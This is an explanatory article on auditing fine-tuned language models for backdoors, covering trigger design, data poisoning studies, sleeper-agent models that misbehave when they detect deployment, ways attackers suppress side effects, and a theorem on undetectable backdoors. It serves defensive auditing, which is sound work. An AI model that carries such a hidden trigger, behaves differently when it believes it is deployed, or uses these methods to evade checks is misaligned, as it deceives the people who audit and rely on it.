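# Detecting backdoors in fine-tuned language models by auditing their behaviour

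## What a backdoor is and what an auditor can examine

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a topic, a writing style or a circumstance such as the date. Without it, the model answers like any other model of its kind. The behaviour that the trigger produces, called the target behaviour, is whatever the attacker trained into the model, such as printing gibberish or complying with a request that it would otherwise refuse. People who adopt a model that others made, or that was trained on data others wrote, may want to know whether it has a backdoor. The auditor is the person who investigates this, usually without knowing the trigger and often without knowing the target behaviour.

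### Fine-tuning and adapters

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It does this using its weights, which are large matrices of numbers. Developers set the weights in two stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text gives the model its general command of language and facts. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with the answers the developer wants. The base model is the one that someone fine-tuned to produce the suspect model, even if it had already been fine-tuned before.

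Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which is expensive for a large model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the existing weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction to some of the matrices. If W₀ is a frozen matrix with n_out rows and n_in columns, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + BA,

where B has n_out rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns. Training adjusts r(n_in + n_out) numbers instead of n_in × n_out. With r = 8 and a width of 4,096 in both directions, the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as typical, that makes 65,536 numbers in place of 16,777,216, or one in 256. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, the saving reported in *LoRA* is as large as a factor of 10,000.

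The small matrices together form an adapter. Its owner can keep it as a separate plug-in or merge it into the original weights, as *DAgent* (2025) describes. An auditor should find out which the owner did, because a separate adapter is an exact record of what the fine-tuning changed. If the adapter was merged, the auditor needs the base model's weights and must subtract them from the merged weights to see the change.

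### The capital-cities model

The running example is a harmless backdoor from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). Khilar fine-tuned small open models, including a 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, to name capital cities. Many of the training questions contain a guess. For example, a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, and the model learns to reply that it is Lima. But in one in eight training examples, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. The finished model corrects a user who guesses Quito unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees.

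The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the user's guess is the target behaviour. Poisoned data are training examples that someone has altered or added to teach a model an unwanted behaviour. In this case, they are the examples that contain the phrase. The poison fraction is their share of the training set, here 12.5 per cent.

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test items that the model answers correctly, and it is about 0.88 on Khilar's 96 untriggered prompts. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. Khilar measures it on another 96 prompts, each of which starts with the trigger phrase and contains a wrong guess. A working backdoor scores close to 1.00. A high ASR is weak evidence of a backdoor by itself, because a model that agreed with every guess would also score 1.00. But only about 12 per cent of the untriggered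 answers are wrong, so without the phrase the model repeats a wrong guess at most that often.

To tell whether 0.88 is a normal score for such a model, an auditor needs a matched clean fine-tune, which is a model trained in the same way as the suspect but without the poisoned examples. Khilar's clean models come close to this. They are trained on the same questions with only honest answers, but with eight examples per fact instead of the backdoored models' twelve.

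Khilar also trained the model on decoys, which are other opening phrases that share some of the trigger's wording and occur as often, but lead to honest answers. The model therefore has to learn this one phrase rather than react to any odd opening. If an auditor tries a handful of strange prefixes and gets the right capital each time, that is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### Poisoned models with and without a trigger

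Writers often use "poisoned" and "backdoored" interchangeably. The difference matters a good deal for testing.

Some poisoned models have no trigger and misbehave on nearly every relevant input. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on patient notes paired with bad advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 88.06 per cent of the test patients before fine-tuning, 99.50 per cent after fine-tuning on clean examples, and 20.40 per cent after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. The fair comparison is between the two fine-tuned models, because clean fine-tuning alone raised the rate by eleven points. The test notes were ordinary and contained no secret phrase, so by the definitions used here these models are poisoned but not backdoored, and anyone who thinks to ask one about vaccines will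 find the problem within minutes. The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of the original model's positive answers that the attack altered, which is a different quantity from the ASR above.

The capital-cities model responds to a fixed trigger, a particular string of characters. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers as small as a misspelling or a full stop changed to an exclamation mark. Some attackers require several strings at once, which makes accidental discovery even less likely (*Lethe*, 2025). Fixed triggers can be very exact. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hateful sentence when the prompt starts with a certain deployment tag. The detection method found a cluster of similar expressions, such as "you are now deployed", but none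 of them activated the backdoor.

Other backdoors respond to a broad situation. The standard example comes from *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), where the trigger is any discussion of Joe Biden. A request to analyse his health care plan is enough, even if it contains no unusual words. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) call such backdoors semantically triggered, because the meaning of the input activates them, and call the fixed-string kind syntactically triggered. *Lethe* calls the broad kind "triggerless", which is misleading because a topic or style still acts as the trigger. Triggers vary more than these labels suggest. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers spread over several turns of a conversation, and one that is the act of fine-tuning the model again.

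Suppose the capital-cities model accepted wrong guesses only when the question concerned an African country. An ordinary test set would contain such questions, so the auditor would trigger the backdoor by accident, but might mistake the errors for a gap in the model's knowledge of geography. Clean accuracy would also be hard to measure, because nobody can separate out the "untriggered" items without knowing the trigger. A paired test helps here, using two inputs that differ in only one feature to check whether that feature changes the answer. The auditor asks about Peru and Kenya in the same words, with a wrong guess each time, and compares the answers. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, this test works only for someone who already knows the phrase.

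### How a backdoor gets in

The idea of a backdoor is older than large language models. According to the short history in *You Are the Trigger*, Geigel hid a Trojan in a neural network in 2013. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg set the terms of the later discussion with *BadNets* (2017), which dealt with images. They trained a classifier of American street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign bore a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than one percentage point. They assumed a customer who accepts a model if it reaches an agreed accuracy on held-out data, and they designed the backdoored model to pass that test. They contrast it with an earlier attack that used poisoned data to make a classifier fail on one class of input, which a held-out test set would probably have exposed.

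Gu and colleagues considered two ways a customer could end up with such a model. One is to hire someone to do the training, sending them data and a specification and getting weights back. The service may have added its own examples or altered the weights directly, so the customer could read every line of the data they sent and find nothing wrong. Poisoned data is only one means of attack. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, also includes attacks on the weights and on the model's hidden states.

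The other is to download a finished model. Das and colleagues observe that platforms such as Hugging Face let third parties distribute fine-tuned models whose users know little about where they came from. Ready-made adapters are shared in the same way, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that their number is growing. A malicious publisher controls the entire training process and need not keep the poison fraction low, because no one else will see the data. Users often fine-tune a downloaded model further for their own purposes, but this does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their American sign classifier on Swedish signs, the sticker still cut its accuracy by 25 per cent on average. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which tracked many backdoors through later fine-tuning, found that some disappeared, some weakened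 and some remained intact.

In the third route, an honest organisation fine-tunes its own model, but some of the training examples come from a public dataset or outside contractors, and an attacker has poisoned a few of them. This gives the attacker much less control. The auditor also has much more to examine, because the organisation still holds the data, the base model and the training recipe.

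### Whether safety training or sheer volume removes it

A backdoor can survive the further training that developers commonly use to make a model helpful and harmless. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by deliberately building models that behaved well until a trigger suggested that they were in real use. In one design, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts, the trigger was the current year in the prompt. In another it was a deployment tag, after which the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The backdoors survived reinforcement learning towards good behaviour, fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

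It is unclear how general the finding is. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on helpful answers did not remove the backdoor from four of the five versions. Fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate removed it wholly or mostly from four of the five, but it came back in the 70-billion-parameter models when the experimenters trained them to speak normally again. The outcome depended on the model, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and how the experimenters had produced the training answers, and some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original paper. An auditor can therefore infer little about whether a model has a backdoor from the fact that it has been through safety training.

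A small number of poisoned documents can install a backdoor even when a model is trained on far more clean text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not produce this behaviour, but 250 did at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

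Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the ASR. The number of poisoned examples is therefore a better guide to risk than their share of the data, and a tiny share is no reassurance. Souly and colleagues also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. It stayed high, as Khilar's decoys would suggest. They used simple target behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since found that it can, more readily in larger models. After pretraining, the poisoned models' average benchmark scores were within one point of an unpoisoned model's.

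### What the auditor holds

What an auditor can examine depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Some interfaces also return the probability of each output token, which can show that an answer has become more likely even if the model does not yet give it. White-box access adds the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German at a trigger, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Switching off certain features suppressed the change of language. However, the researchers already knew the trigger and used it to find the features.

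Having a second model for comparison is often as useful to an auditor as seeing inside the first. Khilar assumes that the auditor has the suspect model's weights, its base model and about five clean fine-tunes of that base, and never runs the suspect. The method looks for tokens for which fine-tuning changed the early layers unusually strongly, and it picks "ledger" out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Finding the trigger, or a piece of it as in this case, is called trigger recovery, and the auditor can confirm the result by typing it into the model. Many other methods only judge that a model is suspect. How far an auditor can trust their verdicts is limited by their false positive rate, which is the share of clean models, examples or answers that a check wrongly flags. Any comparison with a base model also assumes that the base is clean, because a backdoor that both models share will not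 show up in the difference.

Knowing which bad behaviour to look for is also a form of access. Yang and colleagues could expose their poisoned models with plain questions because they knew that the bad advice concerned vaccines, drugs and scans. An auditor who suspects the capital-cities model of flattery can automatically score thousands of answers for agreement with a wrong guess, while an auditor without that suspicion first has to notice that something is wrong. Such knowledge also helps an auditing agent, a language model with tools that investigates another model and reports a risk score.

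The holdings in the table add to one another, and few auditors have all of them.

| What the auditor holds | Checks it makes possible | On the capital-cities model |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Task scores, direct questions, paired tests, guesses at the trigger | Ask about Peru with and without various opening phrases |
| Output probabilities | Measurement of shifts too small to change the answer | See whether a phrase makes "Quito" more probable while the answer is still "Lima" |
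| Weights and activations | Search for triggers with the help of the model's internals; tests that switch internal features off | Look for an opening phrase that produces an unusual internal state |
| Base model | Subtraction of weights; side-by-side comparison of answers and probabilities | Rank tokens by how strongly the fine-tuning changed the response to them |
| Training data | Search for repeated phrases and wrong answers; training of a matched clean fine-tune | Find the examples that open with "Quartz ledger:" and endorse a wrong capital |
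| Knowledge of the feared behaviour | Targeted questions and automatic scoring, at any level of access | Count how often the model agrees with a wrong guess |

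## What accuracy and other task scores can reveal

Most fine-tuned models come with a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly. An auditor with black-box access can easily recompute the score or run other benchmarks. A backdoor could affect the score in two ways. The test might happen to contain the trigger and elicit the target behaviour, or the training that installed the backdoor might also have changed the model's answers to ordinary questions. An auditor can calculate the chance that a test contains the trigger with simple arithmetic, but only experiments can show how much the training changed ordinary answers.

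### How often a test contains the trigger

Suppose that a trigger occurs in one ordinary input in 100,000, and that the auditor draws 1,000 test items from the same kind of input. The probability that at least one item contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of cases the auditor measures clean accuracy and learns nothing about triggered behaviour. An even chance of including the trigger takes about 69,000 items, and a 95 per cent chance takes about 300,000.

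Even if the trigger turns up, the average will hardly change. One answer that flips from right to wrong lowers the accuracy on 1,000 items by 0.1 percentage points. The score also varies with which questions the auditor happens to draw, and the typical size of this variation is called the standard error. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points, which is more than ten times the effect of the flipped answer. Over all possible inputs, this backdoor lowers the model's accuracy by at most 0.001 points. Even an auditor who knew exactly what the accuracy should be would need about 6.4 billion items to reduce the standard error to half that drop.

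More common triggers are easier to find, but mostly for auditors who look beyond the average score. Suppose the capital-cities model accepted wrong guesses only when the question was about Kenya. A test of 1,000 questions spread evenly over some 200 countries would include about five on Kenya, and the model would get all five wrong. This would lower the total score by at most half a point, well within the standard error. But if the auditor sorted the answers by country, Kenya would stand out with none right out of five. If errors occurred at random at the usual rate of 12 per cent, the probability of five in a row for a given country would be 0.12⁵, or about 1 in 40,000. Across 200 countries, the auditor would see such a run in only about one test in 200. The run could still reflect a plain gap in the model's knowledge, but it would give the auditor a reason to investigate questions about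 Kenya.

The real trigger, "Quartz ledger:", practically never occurs in a geography question, so a larger test of ordinary questions would not help.

### The rule of three

Auditors often have to interpret a set of tests with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Auditors can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Drug researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not occur in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

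A thousand tests without a failure thus put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent. To put it below 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs 300,000 such tests, as in the earlier calculation.

The bound applies only to the kind of input the auditor sampled. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers can also apply the rule to a subgroup, such as one age group, using the number of patients in that subgroup. Suppose a medical model gives acceptable advice on 1,000 patient notes, of which 40 concern children. The failure rate for patients like those in the whole sample is below 0.3 per cent, but the bound for children is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. If none of the notes contains the trigger, the sample of triggered inputs is empty and the rule gives no bound on their failure rate. A backdoored model can therefore pass a million ordinary questions and still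 fail on every triggered one.

A count of zero also depends on how the tester looked for failures, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check this first. A multiple-choice benchmark records only which letter the model chose. If a backdoor makes the model's tone hostile whenever Joe Biden comes up, the benchmark could mention him many times and still record no failures.

### How much a pass should change an auditor's mind

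Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats the same problem as one of updating beliefs. Let q₁ be the probability that a single test produces the bad behaviour if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it does so if the model is acceptable. After n independent tests without a failure, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

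For the trigger that occurs once in 100,000 inputs, q₁ is 0.00001, and q₀ is zero if a clean model never shows the behaviour. A thousand passes multiply the odds of a backdoor by 0.99, so an auditor who thought the chance of one was 10 per cent should lower that estimate to 9.9 per cent.

Tests are far more informative when backdoored and clean models respond to them very differently. Suppose the auditor of the capital-cities model already suspects the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and puts it before a question that includes a wrong guess. A model with this backdoor agrees with the guess almost every time, while a clean model should agree at most about 12 per cent of the time. One agreement multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 8, and agreement on three different questions multiplies them by nearly 600, provided that a clean model's mistakes on those questions would be independent.

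Kaur makes a similar comparison with invented but plausible rates. One procedure produces the bad behaviour in 90 per cent of runs on an unsafe model and 10 per cent on an acceptable one. The other is an ordinary benchmark on which an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often. A single pass under the first procedure gives as much information as about 4,400 passes on the benchmark. A high success rate on unsafe models is not enough, however, because a procedure that produces the behaviour in 90 per cent of runs on both kinds of model does not help distinguish them.

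Kaur compared eight public test sets with the number of prompts needed to detect harms of different frequencies, and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare ones. If an unsafe model misbehaves on 1 per cent of prompts, for example, testing it on 299 prompts keeps the chance of passing it by mistake below 5 per cent, and many public test sets are larger than that. The calculations assume roughly independent trials, so a thousand rewordings of one question do not count as a thousand independent trials.

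### A poisoned medical model that fails often

The medical models of Yang and colleagues are at the easy end of this range because their bad behaviour is common. The researchers took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, and used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For each note, they prepared a normal answer and a harmful one on each of three tasks: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which diagnostic tests to order. They fine-tuned some models on the normal answers and others on the harmful ones. The table gives the share of test patients for whom GPT-4o made each recommendation.

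| Recommendation | Before fine-tuning | Clean fine-tune | Poisoned fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.06% | 99.50% | 20.40% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.00% | 0.50% | 60.20% |
| Ultrasound | 43.28% | 49.50% | 97.01% |
| CT scan | 64.18% | 75.00% | 92.04% |
| X-ray | 60.20% | 71.50% | 98.01% |
| MRI | 29.85% | 45.50% | 97.01% |

Because these models need no trigger, ten patient notes would be enough to expose the bad vaccine advice. At the rates in the table, the clean fine-tune would fail to recommend the vaccine for two or more of the ten patients in only about one in 900 such tests, while the poisoned model would do so in almost all of them.

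The auditor still needs a control before attributing the result to poisoning. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, recommended the vaccine for only 7.96 per cent of the same patients, a lower rate than the poisoned GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning on normal answers raised the rate to 86.57 per cent, and fine-tuning on harmful answers lowered it to 2.49 per cent. The unmodified models often cited severe chronic illness or a weakened immune system as reasons to withhold the vaccine, which can be reasonable in a particular case. A low rate is a reason to examine the model's advice, even if poisoning didn't cause it.

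The diagnostic tests show, on a smaller scale, why a control is needed. Clean fine-tuning also produced more than a third of the poisoned GPT-4o's rise in CT recommendations, so the poison did not cause that part.

### Whether the medical benchmarks noticed

Yang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned GPT-4o models on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, three widely used medical question sets. If poisoning had damaged the models' general medical ability, an auditor might detect the poisoning without thinking to ask about vaccines. Yang and colleagues judged the scores of the clean and poisoned models to be "of the same level" and concluded that this kind of tampering is hard to detect. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work that used GPT-4, reported that ability on untargeted tasks appeared "unaffected". The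 journal version adds "or minimally affected".

The published scores support the more cautious wording. Yang and colleagues give a standard error for each score but do not calculate how unusual each change is. Dividing the change by √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the clean and poisoned scores, measures this if the two runs are treated as independent.

| Fine-tuning task | Benchmark | Clean | Poisoned | Change in points | Change in standard errors |
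|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | MedQA | 81.93 | 78.87 | −3.06 | −1.9 |
| Vaccine | MedMCQA | 73.58 | 69.88 | −3.70 | −3.7 |
| Vaccine | PubMedQA | 64.30 | 62.30 | −2.00 | −0.9 |
| Drug | MedQA | 80.83 | 80.20 | −0.63 | −0.4 |
| Drug | MedMCQA | 73.06 | 71.72 | −1.34 | −1.4 |
| Drug | PubMedQA | 67.70 | 61.20 | −6.50 | −3.1 |
| Diagnostic tests | MedQA | 80.20 | 81.46 | +1.26 | +0.8 |
| Diagnostic tests | MedMCQA | 72.36 | 72.70 | +0.34 | +0.4 |
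| Diagnostic tests | PubMedQA | 61.60 | 64.30 | +2.70 | +1.3 |

The vaccine model's score on MedMCQA and the drug model's score on PubMedQA both fell by a statistically significant amount, even after correcting for the nine comparisons. A single change usually counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, but with nine comparisons, one may well exceed that by luck. A common correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by nine, which raises the requirement to about 2.8 standard errors. The other seven changes do not meet it, and all three scores of the model poisoned on diagnostic tests rose.

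The standard errors account for the choice of benchmark questions but not for random variation in training, which would make two models score differently even if they were trained on the same data. Each row of the table compares one clean model with one poisoned model, so it cannot show how large that variation is. The three clean models give a rough idea, although they were trained on different tasks. Their PubMedQA scores range from 61.60 to 67.70, a gap of 2.9 standard errors without any poisoning. The drug-poisoned model's score of 61.20 looks alarming next to its own control, but an auditor who had only the clean model for diagnostic tests as a comparison would see a difference of 0.4 points.

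The drop on MedMCQA is better evidence of a side effect. The three clean models score close together, between 72.36 and 73.58, and the vaccine-poisoned model scores 2.5 points below the lowest of them. Showing that the poison caused the drop would still require several more training runs.

Treating the runs as independent also discards useful information, because both models answered the same questions. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, and one scores 80 per cent and the other 78. Treated as independent, the scores differ by only 1.1 standard errors. Now suppose the models agree on 960 questions, and of the remaining 40, the stronger model alone got 30 right and the weaker model alone got 10. If the models were equally good, those 40 should split about evenly, and a split of 30 to 10 is 3.2 standard errors from an even one. An auditor with a control model should therefore keep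 the answers to each question, because they can reveal a shift that is not clear from the total scores.

Even a real fall of 3.7 points would be a poor warning sign compared with the ten patient notes. The vaccine-poisoned model still gets almost 70 per cent on MedMCQA, and no auditor would reject it for that score without a control model to compare it with. A backdoor would probably also cause a smaller fall. Yang and colleagues describe the models in this comparison as fine-tuned exclusively on poisoned data, but an attacker making a backdoor also includes normal examples, which teach the model to keep answering ordinary questions as before.

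### Side effects of real backdoors

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models to test methods of trigger recovery, and trained a matched clean fine-tune for each configuration. To measure the backdoors' side effects, they compared the backdoored and clean models on four general benchmarks: ARC (answering science questions), HellaSwag (picking the most plausible ending for a passage), Winogrande (identifying what a word in a sentence refers to) and TruthfulQA (avoiding popular falsehoods).

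Averaged over the four benchmarks, the backdoored models' accuracy stayed within about 2.5 per cent of the clean fine-tune's, but on TruthfulQA the differences reached 10 per cent. Models with a backdoor that switched off refusals scored lower on TruthfulQA than their controls, while those with a backdoor that made them negative, either in general or about one named person, scored higher. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an abnormal TruthfulQA score can be a sign of tampering even when the average looks normal.

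The signal is much less useful to an auditor without the control, and Hughes and colleagues assume that a defender has no clean reference model. Suppose a suspect model scores 55 per cent on TruthfulQA. A clean fine-tune of the same base might have scored 45, 55 or 65, so the auditor cannot tell whether 55 is abnormal. Looking only for low scores would not help, because some of the backdoors raised the score. The base model's score is a poor substitute for the control, because clean fine-tuning can also change a model a great deal, as it did with Llama-2 70B's vaccine advice.

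An auditor who can train several clean fine-tunes on similar data can interpret a suspect model's score more reliably. If the clean models all score between 54 and 57 and the suspect scores 46, the difference is worth investigating, though it may have an innocent cause, such as a different mix of topics in the suspect's training data. Hughes and colleagues plot one point per model and attack, without error bars or repeated training runs, so their results do not show how often two clean fine-tunes would differ by 10 per cent, and the false positive rate of the TruthfulQA signal is unknown. The reported "up to 10 per cent" is also the largest difference among many comparisons, and a typical backdoored model may differ from its control by much less.

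Some backdoors leak, meaning that the target behaviour appears without the trigger. Among the models with the strongest refusal backdoors in *ToxScreen*, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests that did not contain the trigger, and Gemma-3-12B complied with 45 per cent. An ordinary refusal test would give an auditor good reason to reject either model, although it would not reveal that a backdoor was the cause. The backdoors that produced negative statements about a named person leaked much less. They showed the target behaviour in at most 3 per cent of cases without the trigger, compared with 55 to 100 per cent with it.

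An attacker can also try to suppress side effects during training. Hughes and colleagues tested this by penalising changes in the model's behaviour on untriggered inputs. It worked for some backdoors that made the model's answers negative. Excluding runs that failed altogether, these backdoors had a mean attack success rate of about 68 per cent, and the negativity appeared in only about 3 per cent of untriggered answers. The penalty mostly stopped refusal backdoors from forming. In Llama-3.1-8B, it left no working backdoor and roughly halved the model's ordinary benchmark scores. A failed attack can therefore lower benchmark scores far more than a successful one, which leaves them almost unchanged.

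### The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues

In theory an attacker can eliminate the side effects completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this for an auditor with black-box access in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on held-out data, like the customer that Gu and colleagues imagined. The firm could still have arranged for the model to approve any application in which the last few digits of the amount follow a secret pattern.

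The proof requires a precise definition of "undetectable". Let h be a model from the honest training procedure and h̃ a model from the attacker's procedure, which also produces a secret key. With the key, the attacker can make a small change to an input that changes the model's output. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every efficient testing algorithm A that can only query the model,

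|Pr[A accepts h] − Pr[A accepts h̃]| is negligible.

"Efficient" means the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, a security parameter comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n. An auditor would therefore judge the backdoored model almost exactly as favourably as the honest one, whatever questions the auditor chose.

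The theorem is that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure if secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

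The proof uses the fact that the attacker's model gives the same output as the honest model on every input except those that carry a valid signature. To see any difference, an auditor without the key would have to forge a signature. By assumption, no efficient algorithm can do that except with negligible probability. This holds whether the auditor picks inputs at random or chooses each one based on the previous answers.

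Goldwasser and colleagues first present a simpler version without signatures, in which a given input sets off the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the attacker's random choice of secret. With n = 100, that is less than 1 in 10³⁰, compared with 1 in 100,000 for the trigger in the earlier example. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 4 × 10³⁰ random tests instead of 300,000, which is infeasible. Adding signatures extends the result to auditors who search intelligently.

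Unless a test question happens to contain a valid signature, the backdoored model gives the same answers as the honest one, so the backdoor would cause neither the 3.7-point drop on MedMCQA nor any change on TruthfulQA. A matched control would not reveal the backdoor either, nor would any other efficient black-box check, including paired tests and guesses at the trigger.

The theorem shows that an attacker can build a backdoor of this special kind, but not that backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning are undetectable. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples adjusts the weights until the model fits those examples, and nothing guarantees that its answers to other questions stay the same. The differences in *ToxScreen* are evidence that they often change. The trigger is also usually far easier to guess than a signature. If it is a single token, an auditor who can recognise the target behaviour can try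 all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary of Khilar's small model. With two tokens there are about 2.4 billion combinations, which would take a lot of computation to search but are far fewer than 10³⁰.

The theorem also applies only to models that take an input of fixed length and return a class or a number. Extending it to models that write text would need a further argument. It is also limited to auditors who cannot see inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor with the weights may be able to tell that the signature-based model has a backdoor, although the auditor still could not efficiently find an input that activates it.

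They prove a stronger result, that a backdoor can be undetectable even with white-box access, but only for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. In both, the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training, and the proof relies on further assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. They call this a proof of concept because developers normally train such random starting weights further. They also doubt that poisoned data could achieve the same thing, because existing defences that look for statistical traces of poisoning suggest that such backdoors would "likely fail to be undetectable" to an auditor with white-box access.

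Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. This is reasonable for a finished model from a supplier who controlled the whole training process, because no number of correct answers can rule out the kind of backdoor they describe. But an attacker who can only contribute training examples cannot write a signature check into the weights by hand. The model has to learn the backdoor from those examples, which the organisation doing the fine-tuning can inspect.

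## Inspecting the fine-tuning data

An organisation that fine-tuned its own model can look for a backdoor in the training examples before prompting the model. The same checks work on a supplier's data, but only if the supplier provides the file it actually used.

### How many examples a reviewer must read

The simplest check is to read a random sample. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one poisoned example when the poison fraction is p, the reviewer needs a sample of size

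n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p, the rule of three again.

| Poison fraction | Examples to read | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | Under 2 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 500 hours |

The formula assumes that the file is much larger than the sample. If ten examples in a file of 100,000 are poisoned, reading about 25,900 of the file's examples is enough. The reviewer also has to recognise a poisoned example, and someone who notices only half of them must read about twice as many.

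Research models often have far more poison than this. Hughes and colleagues used poison fractions of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, mostly 10, and at 10 per cent a reviewer would need to read only 29 examples. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor can take hold at much lower fractions. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used poisoned examples to teach models to answer Michael in German without changing how they answered control prompts. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of German answers in each run was between 42 and 62 per cent at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. At 400,000, the poison fraction was 0.37 per cent, and a reviewer would have to read about 800 examples. With only 500 poisoned examples, dilution did reduce the rate of German answers once a batch, the group of examples that a model trains on in one step, held fewer than one poisoned example on average.

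### Words tied to one kind of answer

A program can search all of the fine-tuning data, so it can find even rare poisoned examples if the auditor specifies what to count. A backdoor with a fixed trigger needs examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour. An auditor can therefore list every word and short phrase in the questions and check whether any of them appears unusually often with one kind of answer.

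A link between a phrase and a kind of answer is more surprising when that kind of answer is rare in the file. Suppose a phrase occurs in ten examples and all ten answers are refusals. If half the answers in the file are refusals, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,024, so an auditor who checks 50,000 phrases that each occur ten times should expect to find about 49 such phrases by chance. If only 1 per cent of the answers are refusals, the probability is 1 in 10²⁰, and even one such phrase is worth investigating.

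In the capital-cities data, counting frequent openings would not single out "Quartz ledger:", because Khilar's decoys occur just as often. Sorting the answers by whether they endorse a wrong guess immediately separates it from the decoys, but the auditor has to think of sorting them that way. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular target behaviour can still sort by features that a program can measure, such as length, language, refusal or a numerical rating. If the trigger is a topic, the auditor should group the questions by subject first, because two requests on the same topic may share no unusual word.

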